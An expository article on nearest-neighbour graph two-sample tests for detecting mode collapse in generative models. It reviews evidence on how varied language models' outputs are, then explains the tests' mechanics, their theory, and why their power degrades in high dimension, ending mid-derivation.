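# Nearest-neighbour graph two-sample tests for detecting mode collapse in generative models, and how their power depends on dimension

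## What is mode collapse, and what can a two-sample test say about it?

Mode collapse is a failure of generative models, which are machine-learning systems that learn from examples to produce new text, images or other data. A collapsed model's outputs cover less of a distribution than they should, because some kinds of output never appear or the outputs of each kind vary too little. Any single output may still look good, so detecting mode collapse requires many outputs and something to compare them with.

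A nearest-neighbour graph two-sample test is one way to make that comparison. The researcher pools a sample generated by the model with a reference sample, such as texts by human writers, and links each point in the pool to the points closest to it. If the two samples come from the same distribution, many links should join points from different samples. Too few such links suggest that the distributions differ. How often the test detects a real difference depends heavily on dimension, the number of coordinates that describe each point. For text, that number is usually in the hundreds or thousands.

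### Four forms of collapse

Strictly, a mode is a peak of a probability distribution. People who work on generative models use the word more loosely for a recognisable kind of output, such as one digit in a set of handwritten digits or one genre of story. Suppose the reference distribution $F$ mixes modes $F_1,\dots,F_K$ in proportions $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$, so that $F=\sum_j \pi_j F_j$, and the model's distribution is $G=\sum_j \rho_j G_j$ over the same modes. Collapse can take four forms, and real models often show several at once.

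A model can miss whole modes, which means $\rho_j=0$ for some kind of output that the reference contains. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse*, call this inter-mode collapse and give the example of an image model that never produces some of the digits it should have learned.

A model can also keep every mode but put too much weight on a few. For example, when a user asks the language model Qwen3 for a random weekday, each day should be equally likely, but it picks Wednesday about 80 percent of the time, according to the LessWrong post *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2*. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated over 1.1 million poems with 16 open-weight models and found that the models have large vocabularies and many rhymes available but hardly use them. The most frequent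 1 percent of content words account for 46 to 62 percent of word occurrences (counting a word once per poem), against 25 percent in a collection of published human poems. The human collection has only 1,442 poems, which do not match the generated ones in form or topic. A bigger corpus also picks up more rare words, which by itself raises the share of the top 1 percent, so little can be concluded from the size of the gap. The long tail of rarely used words is more useful, because it means the unusual options are still there.

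In the third form, the modes are present but too narrow, so each $G_j$ has less spread than $F_j$. For example, a model might generate all ten digits, but each in only a few styles of handwriting. Wu and colleagues call this intra-mode collapse and point out that classifying outputs and counting the classes cannot detect it.

Near-identical outputs are the extreme case of narrowness, and a nearest-neighbour method behaves differently when a point's closest neighbour is practically its copy. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave four models short prompts such as "Write a story" and collected 20,000 stories. Of these stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of 11 words, and over half featured a lighthouse. Among those from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, 56 percent had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The name Elias appeared about 900 times as often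 as in a corpus of contemporary novels. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, analysed more than 750,000 pictures from the image generator Midjourney and found that unrelated prompts repeatedly produced closely similar images.

Mode collapse is easily confused with memorisation and model collapse. Memorisation means reproducing training examples. A model that memorised its whole training set and returned the items in their original proportions would show no mode collapse, while a badly collapsed model has failed to memorise most of the set. Model collapse is the degradation that occurs when each new model trains mainly on the output of the one before. The output typically becomes less varied with each generation, so model collapse can lead to mode collapse, but mode collapse can also occur in a model trained only on human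 data.

The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, a 2014 design in which one network, the generator, produces samples and a second, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real data. If the discriminator learns too slowly, the generator can succeed with a handful of outputs that the discriminator reliably mistakes for real data. Language models are trained differently, and researchers mostly trace their narrowing to post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Verbalized Sampling* attributes much of the narrowing to the people who rate answers for that training, because they tend to prefer familiar text. A small amount of data may be enough to cause it. Hamilton and Mimno searched the post-training data of one open model, OLMo 3, and found their 11 words in under 4 percent of its stories.

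### Are language models narrower than people?

The best-known evidence is weaker on this question than its reputation suggests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended queries to a large set of models and sampled 50 responses per model and query. They measured how similar the responses were by comparing their embeddings, vectors that an encoder network assigns to texts and that should lie close together when the texts have similar meanings. In 79 percent of cases, the average cosine similarity among one model's answers to one query exceeded 0.8, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Random pairs of responses from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

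But answers to different questions are bound to be dissimilar, whoever writes them. Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter comparison from pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas. Those pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceed 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains. Neither comparison includes human answers to the same prompts, however. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the responses compared it to a river, which is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Similarity among model outputs cannot show whether the models have collapsed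 or are imitating people accurately.

Human-written text for comparison is hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but dropped it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) measured how varied language models' answers are in *NoveltyBench*. They counted two responses as distinct if a user who had seen one would still benefit from seeing the other, and trained a classifier to make that judgement at scale. Across the full benchmark, ten samples from Claude 3 Opus contained 2.04 distinct answers on average, and ten from GPT-4o contained 2.88. For comparison, the eight researchers each answered the same 100 prompts from the benchmark. Although they all worked or studied at one institution, their answers were more varied than those of most of the models. The models date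 from 2024 and early 2025, and some small ones did far better (Llama 3.2-1B reached 6.74), so low variety was common but not universal.

The most convincing comparison covers newer systems, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, where people had already posted stories, and gave the same prompts to ten models. They compared each reference story with two candidates, one from the same source and one from another, to see which had the closer narrative. If a source's stories were no more alike than those of other sources, the same-source candidate would be closer about half the time. It was closer 30.8 percent of the time for human stories and between 80 and 90 percent of the time for most of the models.

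An automatic procedure made these judgements, and it agreed with human annotators 82 percent of the time in a check of 100 triplets. The human stories were short, popular pieces by amateurs, so they represent only one kind of human writing. But the human and model stories had matching prompts and the gap is very large, so it seems safe to say that these models write a narrower range of short fiction than people do.

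### The two-sample problem

Each of these studies reduces a collection to one feature, such as a count of distinct answers or an average similarity. The two-sample problem is more general. Suppose $m$ reference points are drawn independently from an unknown distribution $F$, and $n$ generated points independently from an unknown distribution $G$. The task is to decide whether $F$ and $G$ are the same using only these $N=m+n$ points. With texts, the points are usually embeddings, so a conclusion about $F$ and $G$ is strictly about the texts as one encoder represents them. The prompts should also match, because otherwise the test can detect a difference in subject matter that has nothing to do with the model.

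The null hypothesis is that $F=G$. A test computes a number from the data, called the test statistic. The p-value is the probability, if $F=G$, of a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. The researcher fixes a threshold in advance, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below it.

The level of a test is the probability that it rejects when the distributions are equal, which is its false alarm rate. Its power is the probability that it rejects when they differ. A low level is not enough to make a test useful, because a test that never rejects has a level of zero but detects nothing. Power depends on how the distributions differ and by how much, on the sample sizes and on the dimension. If a test has a power of 0.3 against a certain collapse, it will miss that collapse seven times in ten, so a large p-value gives very little reassurance that the collapse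 is absent.

Comparing $F$ and $G$ by estimating the density of each works well in one or two dimensions, but becomes impractical as the dimension grows. A histogram with ten bins along each axis has 100 cells in two dimensions, which a few thousand points will fill, but ten billion cells in ten dimensions. With 300 coordinates and only two bins on each, there are about $2\times10^{90}$ cells, and almost all of them will be empty in any sample anyone could collect.

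Smoother estimators help, but they still need far more data as the dimension grows. A kernel estimate places a small bump on each data point and adds the bumps up. For a density with two continuous derivatives, the average squared error of a well-tuned kernel estimate shrinks in proportion to $N^{-4/(4+d)}$, where $N$ is the number of data points and $d$ is the dimension. Halving the error therefore takes $2^{(4+d)/4}$ times as much data, a factor of about 2.4 in one dimension, 11 in ten dimensions and $10^{23}$ in 300 dimensions.

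These figures somewhat overstate the difficulty, because real embeddings do not use all their coordinates equally. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 60 to 110 directions captured 90 percent of the variance in the embedded metaphors on each topic. But even at $d=60$, halving the error takes about 65,000 times as much data. The intrinsic dimension, meaning the number of directions in which the data vary locally, could be lower still, since data can lie on a curved surface that bends through many directions. Data on such a surface have no density over the full space.

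Deciding whether two distributions are equal is a simpler task than describing both of them, and it doesn't require estimating their densities. A point's nearest neighbour is the closest other point in the pooled sample. Finding it requires distances between pairs of points, which are as easy to define in 1,000 dimensions as in two, though they may not remain informative.

### Unequal does not mean collapsed

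If a model has collapsed relative to the reference, then $F\neq G$, but $F\neq G$ does not imply collapse. Rejecting the null hypothesis in any two-sample test therefore shows only that the distributions differ. The model's outputs could differ from the reference in length or phrasing without being less varied.

A model's output can also differ from the real data by being too varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two independent answers to the same question coincide, and divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio above 1 indicates collapse, and one below 1 indicates too much diversity. On opinion surveys, three of the four small models they tried had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 before any fine-tuning. On programming problems, where they scored programs by structural similarity, the medians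 ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and two of the models were more varied than the human programmers. Given enough data, a good two-sample test should reject in both cases, and its p-value would not distinguish them.

Collapse also tends to come with other differences. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) forbade models to use 20 overused character names. Llama 3.3 70B then named 78 characters Zorvath across roughly 200 stories. This is a concentration, but on a name that hardly appears in human fiction, so a test might reject because the generated stories lie where few human stories do, because they lie close together, or both.

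The definition of collapse includes the word "should", and the choice of reference sample determines what that means before anyone computes a statistic. Zhang and colleagues note that one person will give the same answer every time someone asks for the best car to buy, while a crowd will name many cars. A model that always recommends the same car has collapsed relative to a sample of the crowd's answers, but not relative to repeated answers from one consistent adviser.

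A two-sample test can also detect a difference when a model gives answers in the wrong proportions but is no less varied. Suppose 70 percent of people answer a question with "tea" and 30 percent with "coffee", and a model gives the two answers in the opposite proportions. A test with enough answers will detect the difference, but the model's answers are exactly as varied as the human ones.

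## How does counting edges between samples detect a difference without estimating densities?

If the reference and generated distributions differ, some regions hold mostly reference points and others mostly generated ones, so neighbours tend to come from the same sample. The test counts how often they do, which measures how well the two samples mix.

### The procedure

The steps below follow Schilling (1986), in *Multivariate Two-Sample Tests Based on Nearest Neighbors*, who also described the permutation version.

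1. Pool the $m$ reference points and the $n$ generated points into one set of $N=m+n$ points.
2. Set the labels aside, so that nothing in the next step depends on which sample a point came from.
3. Draw an edge from each point to each of its $k$ closest points. This produces the nearest-neighbour graph, which has $kN$ directed edges.
4. Restore the labels and count the cross-edges, which join a reference point and a generated point. All other edges are within-sample edges.
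5. Reshuffle the labels many times on the same graph, always keeping $m$ reference labels and $n$ generated ones, and count the cross-edges each time.
6. Reject the null hypothesis if the observed count is unusually low. With 999 reshuffles, the p-value is the number of reshuffled counts at or below the observed one, plus one, divided by 1,000.

The edges have a direction because the nearest-neighbour relation is not always mutual. An isolated point may have its nearest neighbour in a distant cluster, but that neighbour has closer points within the cluster. When two points are each other's nearest neighbours, both edges between them count. Schilling breaks ties at random, which matters for language models because they sometimes return the same text twice.

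Kanekar (2025), in *Power properties of the two-sample test based on the nearest neighbors graph*, explains why reshuffling works. If $F=G$, drawing all $N$ points first and then assigning the labels at random would produce the same kind of data. The real labelling is then just another random labelling, so its edge count should not be unusual among the counts from reshuffled labels. This holds in any dimension, for any $k$ and for any distance that ignores the labels, provided the points are independent draws. A poor choice of distance can reduce power, but it cannot raise the false alarm rate.

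The expected count under the null hypothesis takes one line to derive. Under a random labelling, the two ends of any given edge have different labels with probability $2mn/(N(N-1))$. There are $kN$ edges, so the expected number of cross-edges is

$$kN\cdot\frac{2mn}{N(N-1)}=\frac{2kmn}{N-1}.$$

If two samples of equal size come from the same distribution, we expect slightly more than half of the graph's edges to join a point from one sample to a point from the other, whatever the graph's shape.

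### Eight points on a line

Suppose the reference points are 1.0, 2.1, 5.0 and 7.0, and the generated points are 5.2, 5.5, 5.6 and 5.9. The generated points bunch together in a small part of the reference range, as they might under mode collapse. With $k=1$, the graph has eight edges.

| Point | Sample | Nearest neighbour | Type of edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | reference | 2.1 | within-sample |
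| 2.1 | reference | 1.0 | within-sample |
| 5.0 | reference | 5.2 | cross |
| 5.2 | generated | 5.0 | cross |
| 5.5 | generated | 5.6 | within-sample |
| 5.6 | generated | 5.5 | within-sample |
| 5.9 | generated | 5.6 | within-sample |
| 7.0 | reference | 5.9 | cross |

The graph has 3 cross-edges, against an expected $2\cdot4\cdot4/7\approx4.57$. There are only 70 ways to choose which four of the eight points carry the reference label, so random reshuffling is unnecessary.

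| Cross-edges | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labellings | 2 | 4 | 12 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Eighteen labellings give 3 cross-edges or fewer, so the p-value is $18/70\approx0.26$. The count is lower than expected, but one this low would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Only a count of zero would lead to rejection at the 0.05 level, with a p-value of $2/70\approx0.03$, since a single cross-edge already gives $6/70\approx0.09$. Eight points are enough to show how the test works, but far too few to detect a subtle difference.

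### How much the count varies by chance

If the edges were independent, the share of within-sample edges would have a variance of about $0.25/N$ for $k=1$ and samples of equal size. The real variance is larger because two points that are each other's nearest neighbours produce either two cross-edges or two within-sample edges. It is about $(1+p)/(4N)$, where $p$ is the proportion of points in such pairs. In two dimensions $p$ is about 0.62 in large samples, which gives Schilling's figure of $0.405/N$.

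That figure changes little with dimension. Schilling's values for $k=1$ fall from 0.417 in one dimension to a limit of 0.375 as the dimension grows. Henze (1988) proved in *A Multivariate Two-Sample Test* that, for any distance that comes from a norm, the values also do not depend on the points' distribution. With large samples, a researcher can therefore skip the reshuffling and compare the count with a normal distribution.

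Increasing $k$ reduces the noise by averaging over more edges. Schilling applied the test to 100 irises, 50 from each of two similar species, using only sepal length and width. If the two species have the same distribution, about 49.5 percent of edges should join irises of the same species. With $k=3$ the share was 60.0 percent, which is 2.7 standard deviations above the expected value. With $k=10$ the share was only slightly higher, at 61.5 percent, but this was 5.5 standard deviations above the expected value.

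The count contains no information when $k=N-1$, because every point then has an edge to every other point and all labellings give exactly $2mn$ cross-edges. The normal approximation can also fail when $k$ is very large. Athreya, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Third and Fourth Moment Phenomena for Monochromatic Edges*, treat the null hypothesis as a random two-colouring of a fixed graph. They use an undirected version of the nearest-neighbour graph and let the sample sizes vary at random. If the expected sample sizes differ, the approximation holds however fast $k$ grows. If they are equal, the paper's guarantee requires $k$ to be fixed or to grow more slowly than $N$.

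### Other ways to draw the graph

The idea of counting edges began with the Wald–Wolfowitz runs test for a single coordinate. The test sorts the pooled values and counts the runs, which are unbroken stretches of points from the same sample. Few runs mean the samples are poorly mixed. Points with several coordinates have no natural order, so the test does not carry over directly. Rosenbaum (2005) reports in *An exact distribution-free test comparing two multivariate distributions based on adjacency* that Weiss tried in 1959 to replace runs with non-overlapping spheres around the points of one sample, but the null distribution of the resulting statistic was unknown.

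Friedman and Rafsky (1979), in *Multivariate Generalizations of the Wald-Wolfowitz and Smirnov Two-Sample Tests*, used the minimum spanning tree as a better replacement. This is the set of $N-1$ edges that connects all the points with the smallest total length. On a line, the tree links each point to the next, so the number of runs is one more than the number of cross-edges, the edges that join the two samples. Cross-edges can still be counted in higher dimensions. Bhattacharya (2015), in *Asymptotic Distribution and Detection Thresholds for Two-Sample Tests Based on Geometric Graphs*, credits Friedman and Rafsky with also suggesting the nearest-neighbour graph. Schilling and Henze then worked out its theory. One advantage of this graph is that each point's edges depend only on its own neighbours, whereas the tree has to connect all the points, including clusters that are far apart.

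The exact null distribution of both tests depends on the shape of the graph. The variance of Friedman and Rafsky's count, for instance, depends on how many pairs of edges meet at a common point. Rosenbaum avoided this by dividing the points into pairs so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible, then counting the pairs that contain one point from each sample. Every point belongs to exactly one pair, so the graph has the same shape for every data set, and a short formula gives the exact null distribution. The expected number of mixed pairs is $mn/(N-1)$. But finding the best pairing is slow, taking on the order of $N^3$ operations.

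All three methods apply to the eight points above.

| Graph | Edges | Cross-edges | Expected | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, $k=1$ | 8 | 3 | 4.57 | 0.26 |
| Minimum spanning tree | 7 | 2 | 4.00 | 0.11 |
| Optimal pairing | 4 | 2 | 2.29 | 0.77 |

Optimal pairing does worst here, and with eight points it could never reject at the 0.05 level. But one small example is not enough to rank the methods, and in Rosenbaum's own example optimal pairing gave a smaller p-value than the spanning tree. He compared brain scans of nine patients with blood-vessel abnormalities and nine healthy people, using two measurements of how strongly language tasks activated the left side of the brain relative to the right. Only one of the nine pairs was mixed, the fewest possible with two groups of nine, and the p-value was 0.026. The spanning tree on the same distances had 6 cross-edges where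 9 were expected, for a p-value of about 0.07.

Rosenbaum's simulations are more useful for judging whether tests of this kind suit mode collapse. He compared his test with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard one-coordinate test based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Each sample had 50 points. When one distribution was a normal curve and the other had five narrow peaks, with the same overall mean and variance, the pairing test had a power of 0.98 and Kolmogorov–Smirnov had 0.16. When the two distributions were normal curves one standard deviation apart, the pairing test had a power of 0.37 and Kolmogorov–Smirnov had 0.98. A model that repeats a few stock outputs resembles the five peaks more than the shifted curve, which is encouraging, although text embeddings have far more than one coordinate.

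### Counting edges as classification

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each point the label of the closest other point. Its leave-one-out accuracy is the share of points it labels correctly this way. For $k=1$, the label is correct exactly when the point's edge is within-sample. If $C$ is the number of cross-edges, the accuracy is $1-C/N$, or 62.5 percent for the eight points above. The graph test with $k=1$ is equivalent to testing whether this classifier can tell the two samples apart better than chance.

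*An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* (2018) uses the accuracy in this way to evaluate image models. With large samples of equal size, an accuracy near 50 percent means the distributions match. An accuracy well below 50 percent is also a bad sign. If the generated sample is an exact copy of the reference sample, each point's nearest neighbour is its copy in the other sample, and the accuracy is 0 percent. A test that rejects only when there are too few cross-edges would then return a p-value of 1. The reference sample should consist of texts or images that the model did not see in training, because otherwise memorisation can hide a real difference.

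The same study reports that when image models collapse, most neighbours of both real and generated images tend to be generated images. It computes the accuracy separately for the real and generated samples because a single total would not show this pattern.

Friedman pointed out in *On Multivariate Goodness–of–Fit and Two–Sample Testing* that any other classifier could replace the nearest neighbour. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) train the classifier on one part of the pooled data and measure its accuracy on the rest. Under the null hypothesis, each guess on the held-out data is like an independent coin flip, so the number of correct guesses follows a binomial distribution.

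Because of the mutual pairs, the leave-one-out accuracy does not follow a binomial distribution. In two dimensions with $k=1$, a binomial test at a nominal level of 0.05 would have a false alarm rate of almost 0.10. Holding out half of the data avoids the problem and requires only about a quarter more points to reach the same precision, since the variance of the accuracy is then $0.25/(N/2)=0.5/N$ instead of $0.405/N$.

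### What the count converges to

Let $a=m/N$ and $b=n/N$ be the proportions of reference and generated points in the pool, and suppose that $F$ and $G$ have densities $f$ and $g$. Around a location $x$, the pooled points have density $af(x)+bg(x)$. The fraction of them that belong to the reference sample is

$$r(x)=\frac{af(x)}{af(x)+bg(x)}.$$

As $N$ grows, a point and its nearest neighbours move closer together, until $r$ is practically the same at both ends of an edge. The two labels then behave like two independent draws, each of which is "reference" with probability $r(x)$. They differ with probability $2r(x)(1-r(x))$. Averaging this over the pooled density gives the limiting share of cross-edges, and the share of within-sample edges is what remains:

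$$1-2ab\int\frac{f(x)g(x)}{af(x)+bg(x)}\,dx.$$

The step that needs care is the independence of the labels, since fixed sample sizes tie them together slightly. Henze and Penrose (1999), in *On the Multivariate Runs Test*, who proved the limit for the minimum spanning tree, dealt with this by letting the two sample sizes vary at random. Given the positions of all the points, the labels are then exactly independent. The last step is to show that going back to fixed sizes changes the count by a negligible amount. Schilling derived the same limit for the nearest-neighbour graph, and Kanekar extended it to a $k$ that increases with the sample size, provided it increases more slowly than $N$. (Kanekar and Bhattacharya count only the edges that run from the first sample to the second, so their limits for cross-edges are half as large.)

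A little algebra shows why the test works against any difference. The average of $r$ over the pooled density is always $a$, because that is the overall proportion of reference points. The limiting share of within-sample edges can therefore be written as

$$1-2ab+2\,\mathrm{Var}(r),$$

where the variance is also over the pooled density. If $F=G$, then $r$ equals $a$ everywhere, the variance is zero and the share is $1-2ab$, or one half for equal samples. If the densities differ on any region with positive probability, $r$ varies from place to place and the share is higher. The excess stays fixed as $N$ grows, while the random variation in the count shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. So the power tends to one.

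This property, called consistency, covers all forms of mode collapse. Friedman and Rafsky conjectured that their test would have power against general alternatives, and Henze and Penrose proved it. Bhattacharya later proved consistency for both the tree and the nearest-neighbour graph with a single argument. Rosenbaum's version is also consistent for distributions with finitely many possible values, such as answers chosen from a fixed list.

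The test doesn't estimate $f$ or $g$, although both appear in the limit. The label of one neighbour is a single observation of $r$ near that point, and is too noisy to estimate $r$ there. But the test only needs an average over the whole pool, and the errors at thousands of points largely cancel out. Similarly, a national poll can estimate a country's average opinion from one respondent per town, even though one respondent is too few to estimate the average opinion in any particular town.

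Consistency does not establish how many points are enough. The argument also needs neighbours to be close together, and the typical distance to a nearest neighbour shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$, which is slow when the dimension $d$ is high. For $N=1{,}000$, this factor is 0.001 in one dimension, 0.5 in ten and 0.98 in 300. Schilling found signs of the problem in ten dimensions. He simulated two normal distributions whose centres were one standard deviation apart, with 100 points in each sample and $k=3$. The large-sample theory predicted a power of 0.97, but the test rejected in only 67 of 100 trials.

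### Applying the limit to missing modes

Suppose the reference distribution consists of well-separated modes. A model drops some of them and reproduces the rest perfectly, in their original proportions. Let $c$ be the share of the reference distribution in the modes the model keeps, and let the two samples have equal size.

The missing modes contain only reference points, which make up $(1-c)/2$ of the pool, and all of their edges are within-sample edges. The kept modes contain the other $(1+c)/2$ of the pool. There, reference and generated points occur in the ratio $c$ to 1, so two neighbours share a label with probability $(1+c^2)/(1+c)^2$. Adding the two parts gives

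$$\frac{1-c}{2}+\frac{1+c}{2}\cdot\frac{1+c^2}{(1+c)^2}=\frac{1}{1+c}.$$

When all modes are equally common, the share of within-sample edges tends to 0.667 instead of 0.5 for a model that keeps half of them, and to 0.526 for one that keeps nine tenths.

The test has about 50 percent power when the expected share equals the rejection threshold, which is 1.645 standard deviations above one half at a one-sided level of 0.05. With Schilling's variance of $0.405/N$ for $d=2$ and $k=1$, this power requires a sample size of $N\approx4.4\left(\frac{1+c}{1-c}\right)^2$.

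| Share of the reference distribution kept | Limiting share of within-sample edges | Pooled points for 50% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.667 | 40 |
| 0.80 | 0.556 | 360 |
| 0.90 | 0.526 | 1,600 |
| 0.99 | 0.503 | 174,000 |

Mild collapse takes many more points to detect than severe collapse, which is easy to detect. When little is missing, halving the missing share roughly quadruples the number of points needed. A larger $k$ reduces that number considerably. With $k=3$ and Schilling's variance for that case, the third row needs about 570 points instead of 1,600.

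The test's ability to detect missing modes depends on their total probability, not their number. If a model lacked dozens of unusual story genres that together make up 1 percent of human writing, the test would need well over a hundred thousand texts to have an even chance of detecting the loss.

The formula also gives an upper limit on how much of the reference distribution a model can be missing. If the model misses a share $1-c$, the share of within-sample edges is at least $1/(1+c)$, because any further difference between the samples can only make $r$ more uneven and so increase the share of these edges. So if the share of within-sample edges settles at $s$ in large samples of equal size, the model misses at most $2-1/s$ of the reference distribution, which is about 10 percent for $s=0.526$.

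The true loss may be much lower. The model that reverses the 70–30 split between "tea" and "coffee" has lost none of the reference distribution, but its limiting share of within-sample edges is 0.58, the same as for a model that has lost 28 percent of it.

Missing modes are an easier case for the test than the general theory suggests, because neighbours do not have to be very close. Inside a kept mode, the two samples have the same distribution, so it doesn't matter which of the mode's points is the nearest neighbour. A missing mode contains only reference points. The value $1/(1+c)$ therefore holds in any dimension as long as nearest neighbours belong to the same mode.

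That condition fails when the missing modes are rare and numerous. With 1,600 pooled points, a model that misses 10 percent of the reference distribution leaves about 80 reference points in modes it never produces. If those points are spread over 400 equally rare kinds of text, about four in five of them will be the only one of their kind in the sample. The nearest neighbour of such a point must be of another kind, usually one that the model does produce, and among the kinds it produces, a generated neighbour is slightly more likely than a reference one.

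## Why can the number of cross-edges miss a collapse, and which counts reveal it?

The test can also miss a model whose outputs vary too little. If generated points bunch together inside the region that the reference sample covers, their nearest neighbours are mostly other generated points, which should reduce the number of cross-edges. But in high dimension, more reference points have generated points as nearest neighbours. These extra cross-edges offset the missing ones, so the total hardly changes.

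### How distances behave in high dimension

Let $s^2$ and $t^2$ be the variances of the reference and generated distributions, each averaged over the $d$ coordinates, and let $v^2$ be the squared difference between their means, averaged the same way. In a typical coordinate, the squared difference between two independent reference points averages $2s^2$, because each point contributes its own variance. The squared distance between the points is the sum of $d$ such terms, so dividing it by $d$ gives an average of many terms, which settles near $2s^2$ as the dimension grows. The same reasoning applies to the distance between two generated points and the distance between a reference point and a generated point.

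| Pair of points | Squared distance per coordinate |
|---|---|
| Two reference points | $2s^2$ |
| Two generated points | $2t^2$ |
| One of each | $s^2+t^2+v^2$ |

Biswas and Ghosh prove these limits in *A Nonparametric Two-Sample Test Applicable to High Dimensional Data* for coordinates with bounded fourth moments and weak dependence. For independent normal coordinates with equal variances, the squared distance between two points of the same sample has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/d}$, which is 14 percent in 100 dimensions and 4.5 percent in 1,000. If the coordinates are strongly correlated, the average contains fewer independent terms and varies more. The number of directions in which the data vary appreciably is then a better guide than the number of coordinates.

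Now suppose the generated sample has less spread, so that $t<s$. Generated points are closer to one another than to reference points, because $2t^2$ is the smallest of the three values. A reference point is also closer to generated points than to other reference points if $s^2+t^2+v^2<2s^2$, or equivalently

$$v^2<s^2-t^2.$$

So if the shift is small compared with the loss of variance, nearly every point in either sample has a generated nearest neighbour.

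When the two distributions share a centre and the dimension is high, two independent deviations from the centre are almost perpendicular. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two points is then roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre. The reference points form an outer layer at a distance of about $s\sqrt d$ from the centre, and the generated points form an inner layer at about $t\sqrt d$. The nearest neighbours of an outer point therefore tend to be the points closest to the centre, which are generated points, whatever direction the outer point lies in.

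In the extreme case, all $k$ edges from each of the $m$ reference points go to generated points, and no edges go from generated points to reference points, so there are $km$ cross-edges. With 20 points in each sample and $k=3$, the count is 60. This is close to the $2\cdot3\cdot20\cdot20/39\approx61.5$ expected under the null hypothesis, even though the samples are very poorly mixed.

*On High-Dimensional Modifications of Some Graph-Based Two-Sample Tests* (Sarkar, Biswas and Ghosh, 2018) simulates this case with 20 points per sample in 250 dimensions. One sample was standard normal, and the other had a mean of 0.2 in every coordinate and a variance that was reduced step by step. Here $v^2=0.04$, so the trouble should begin once the narrower sample's variance falls below 0.96. As the variance fell further, the power of the nearest-neighbour test dropped to zero, although the two distributions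 were becoming easier to tell apart. Power can fall below the level of the test because the number of cross-edges stops varying, and if it is about 60 in every run, it is never low enough for the test to reject.

Unequal sample sizes change the result. In the extreme case, the ratio of observed to expected cross-edges is $(N-1)/(2n)$. With twice as many reference points as generated ones, the count is about 50 percent above its expected value. Biswas and Ghosh proved that the power of a test at the 0.05 level then tends to zero as the dimension grows, and that a reference sample about 11 percent larger than the generated one is enough to cause this. With twice as many generated points as reference ones, the count is about 25 percent below its expected value, and the test can reject. Collecting extra generated points is a partial remedy, but it would make the test miss the opposite fault,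 a model whose outputs vary too much.

### A spanning tree with 979 cross-edges

Chen and Friedman (2013), in *A new graph-based two-sample test for multivariate and object data*, showed how close the cancellation can be. They drew two samples of 1,000 points in 100 dimensions. One was standard normal, and the other had a centre one unit away and a standard deviation of 1.1 in each coordinate. Here $v^2$ is only 0.01, while the variances differ by 0.21.

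The minimum spanning tree on the pooled points should have about 1,000 cross-edges if the distributions are equal. In a typical run it had 979, and the test did not reject equality.

| Edges | Observed | Expected under the null |
|---|---|---|
| Within the tighter sample | 991 | 499.5 |
| Within the wider sample | 29 | 499.5 |
| Cross-edges | 979 | 1,000 |

One within-sample count is 491.5 above its expected value and the other is 470.5 below. The cross-edge total depends only on their sum, which is just 21 above its expected value. When Chen and Friedman kept the shift but gave both samples the same spread, the test usually rejected the null hypothesis, so the difference in spread had concealed the shift.

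The pattern is clear even though the three kinds of distance still overlap considerably in 100 dimensions. This is because a nearest neighbour is the smallest of many distances, and a modest difference in the average has a large effect in the lower tail. Suppose that distances to two groups follow normal curves of the same width, with one centred 0.7 standard deviations lower. The closer group then has about eight times as many distances that are more than three standard deviations below the higher centre.

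The pattern also occurs in real data. Chen and Friedman compared 330 daily networks of phone calls among staff and students at one institute, and measured the distance between two days by the number of caller–recipient pairs that differed. Their denser graph, made of three successive spanning trees, had 535 cross-edges between weekdays and weekends, well above the expected 403.3, so a test that rejects only when there are too few cross-edges would not reject. But there were 327 edges among weekdays, against an expected 504.2, and 125 among weekends, against an expected 79.5. Weekend calls seem to have followed a more stable pattern, which Chen and Friedman attribute to personal relationships changing less than professional ones. Weekdays were both the larger and the more varied sample, and this combination pushes the cross-edge count up. Chen (2026), in *Cursive*, likewise notes that the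 count can rise above its null value when the wider sample loses more edges than the tighter one gains.

### Why more data rarely helps

The cross-edge test is consistent in any fixed dimension, so a large enough sample must eventually reveal a difference in spread. Chen and Friedman used a packing argument to estimate how large. Picture the outer layer as a sphere of radius 1, with an inner point at its centre. If all the outer points are more than one unit apart, each of them is closer to the centre than to any other outer point. To estimate how many points fit on the sphere at this spacing, they divided its surface area by the volume of a $(d-1)$-dimensional ball of radius one half:

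$$\frac{\sqrt{\pi}\,d\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d+1}{2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac d2+1\right)}\,2^{d-1}.$$

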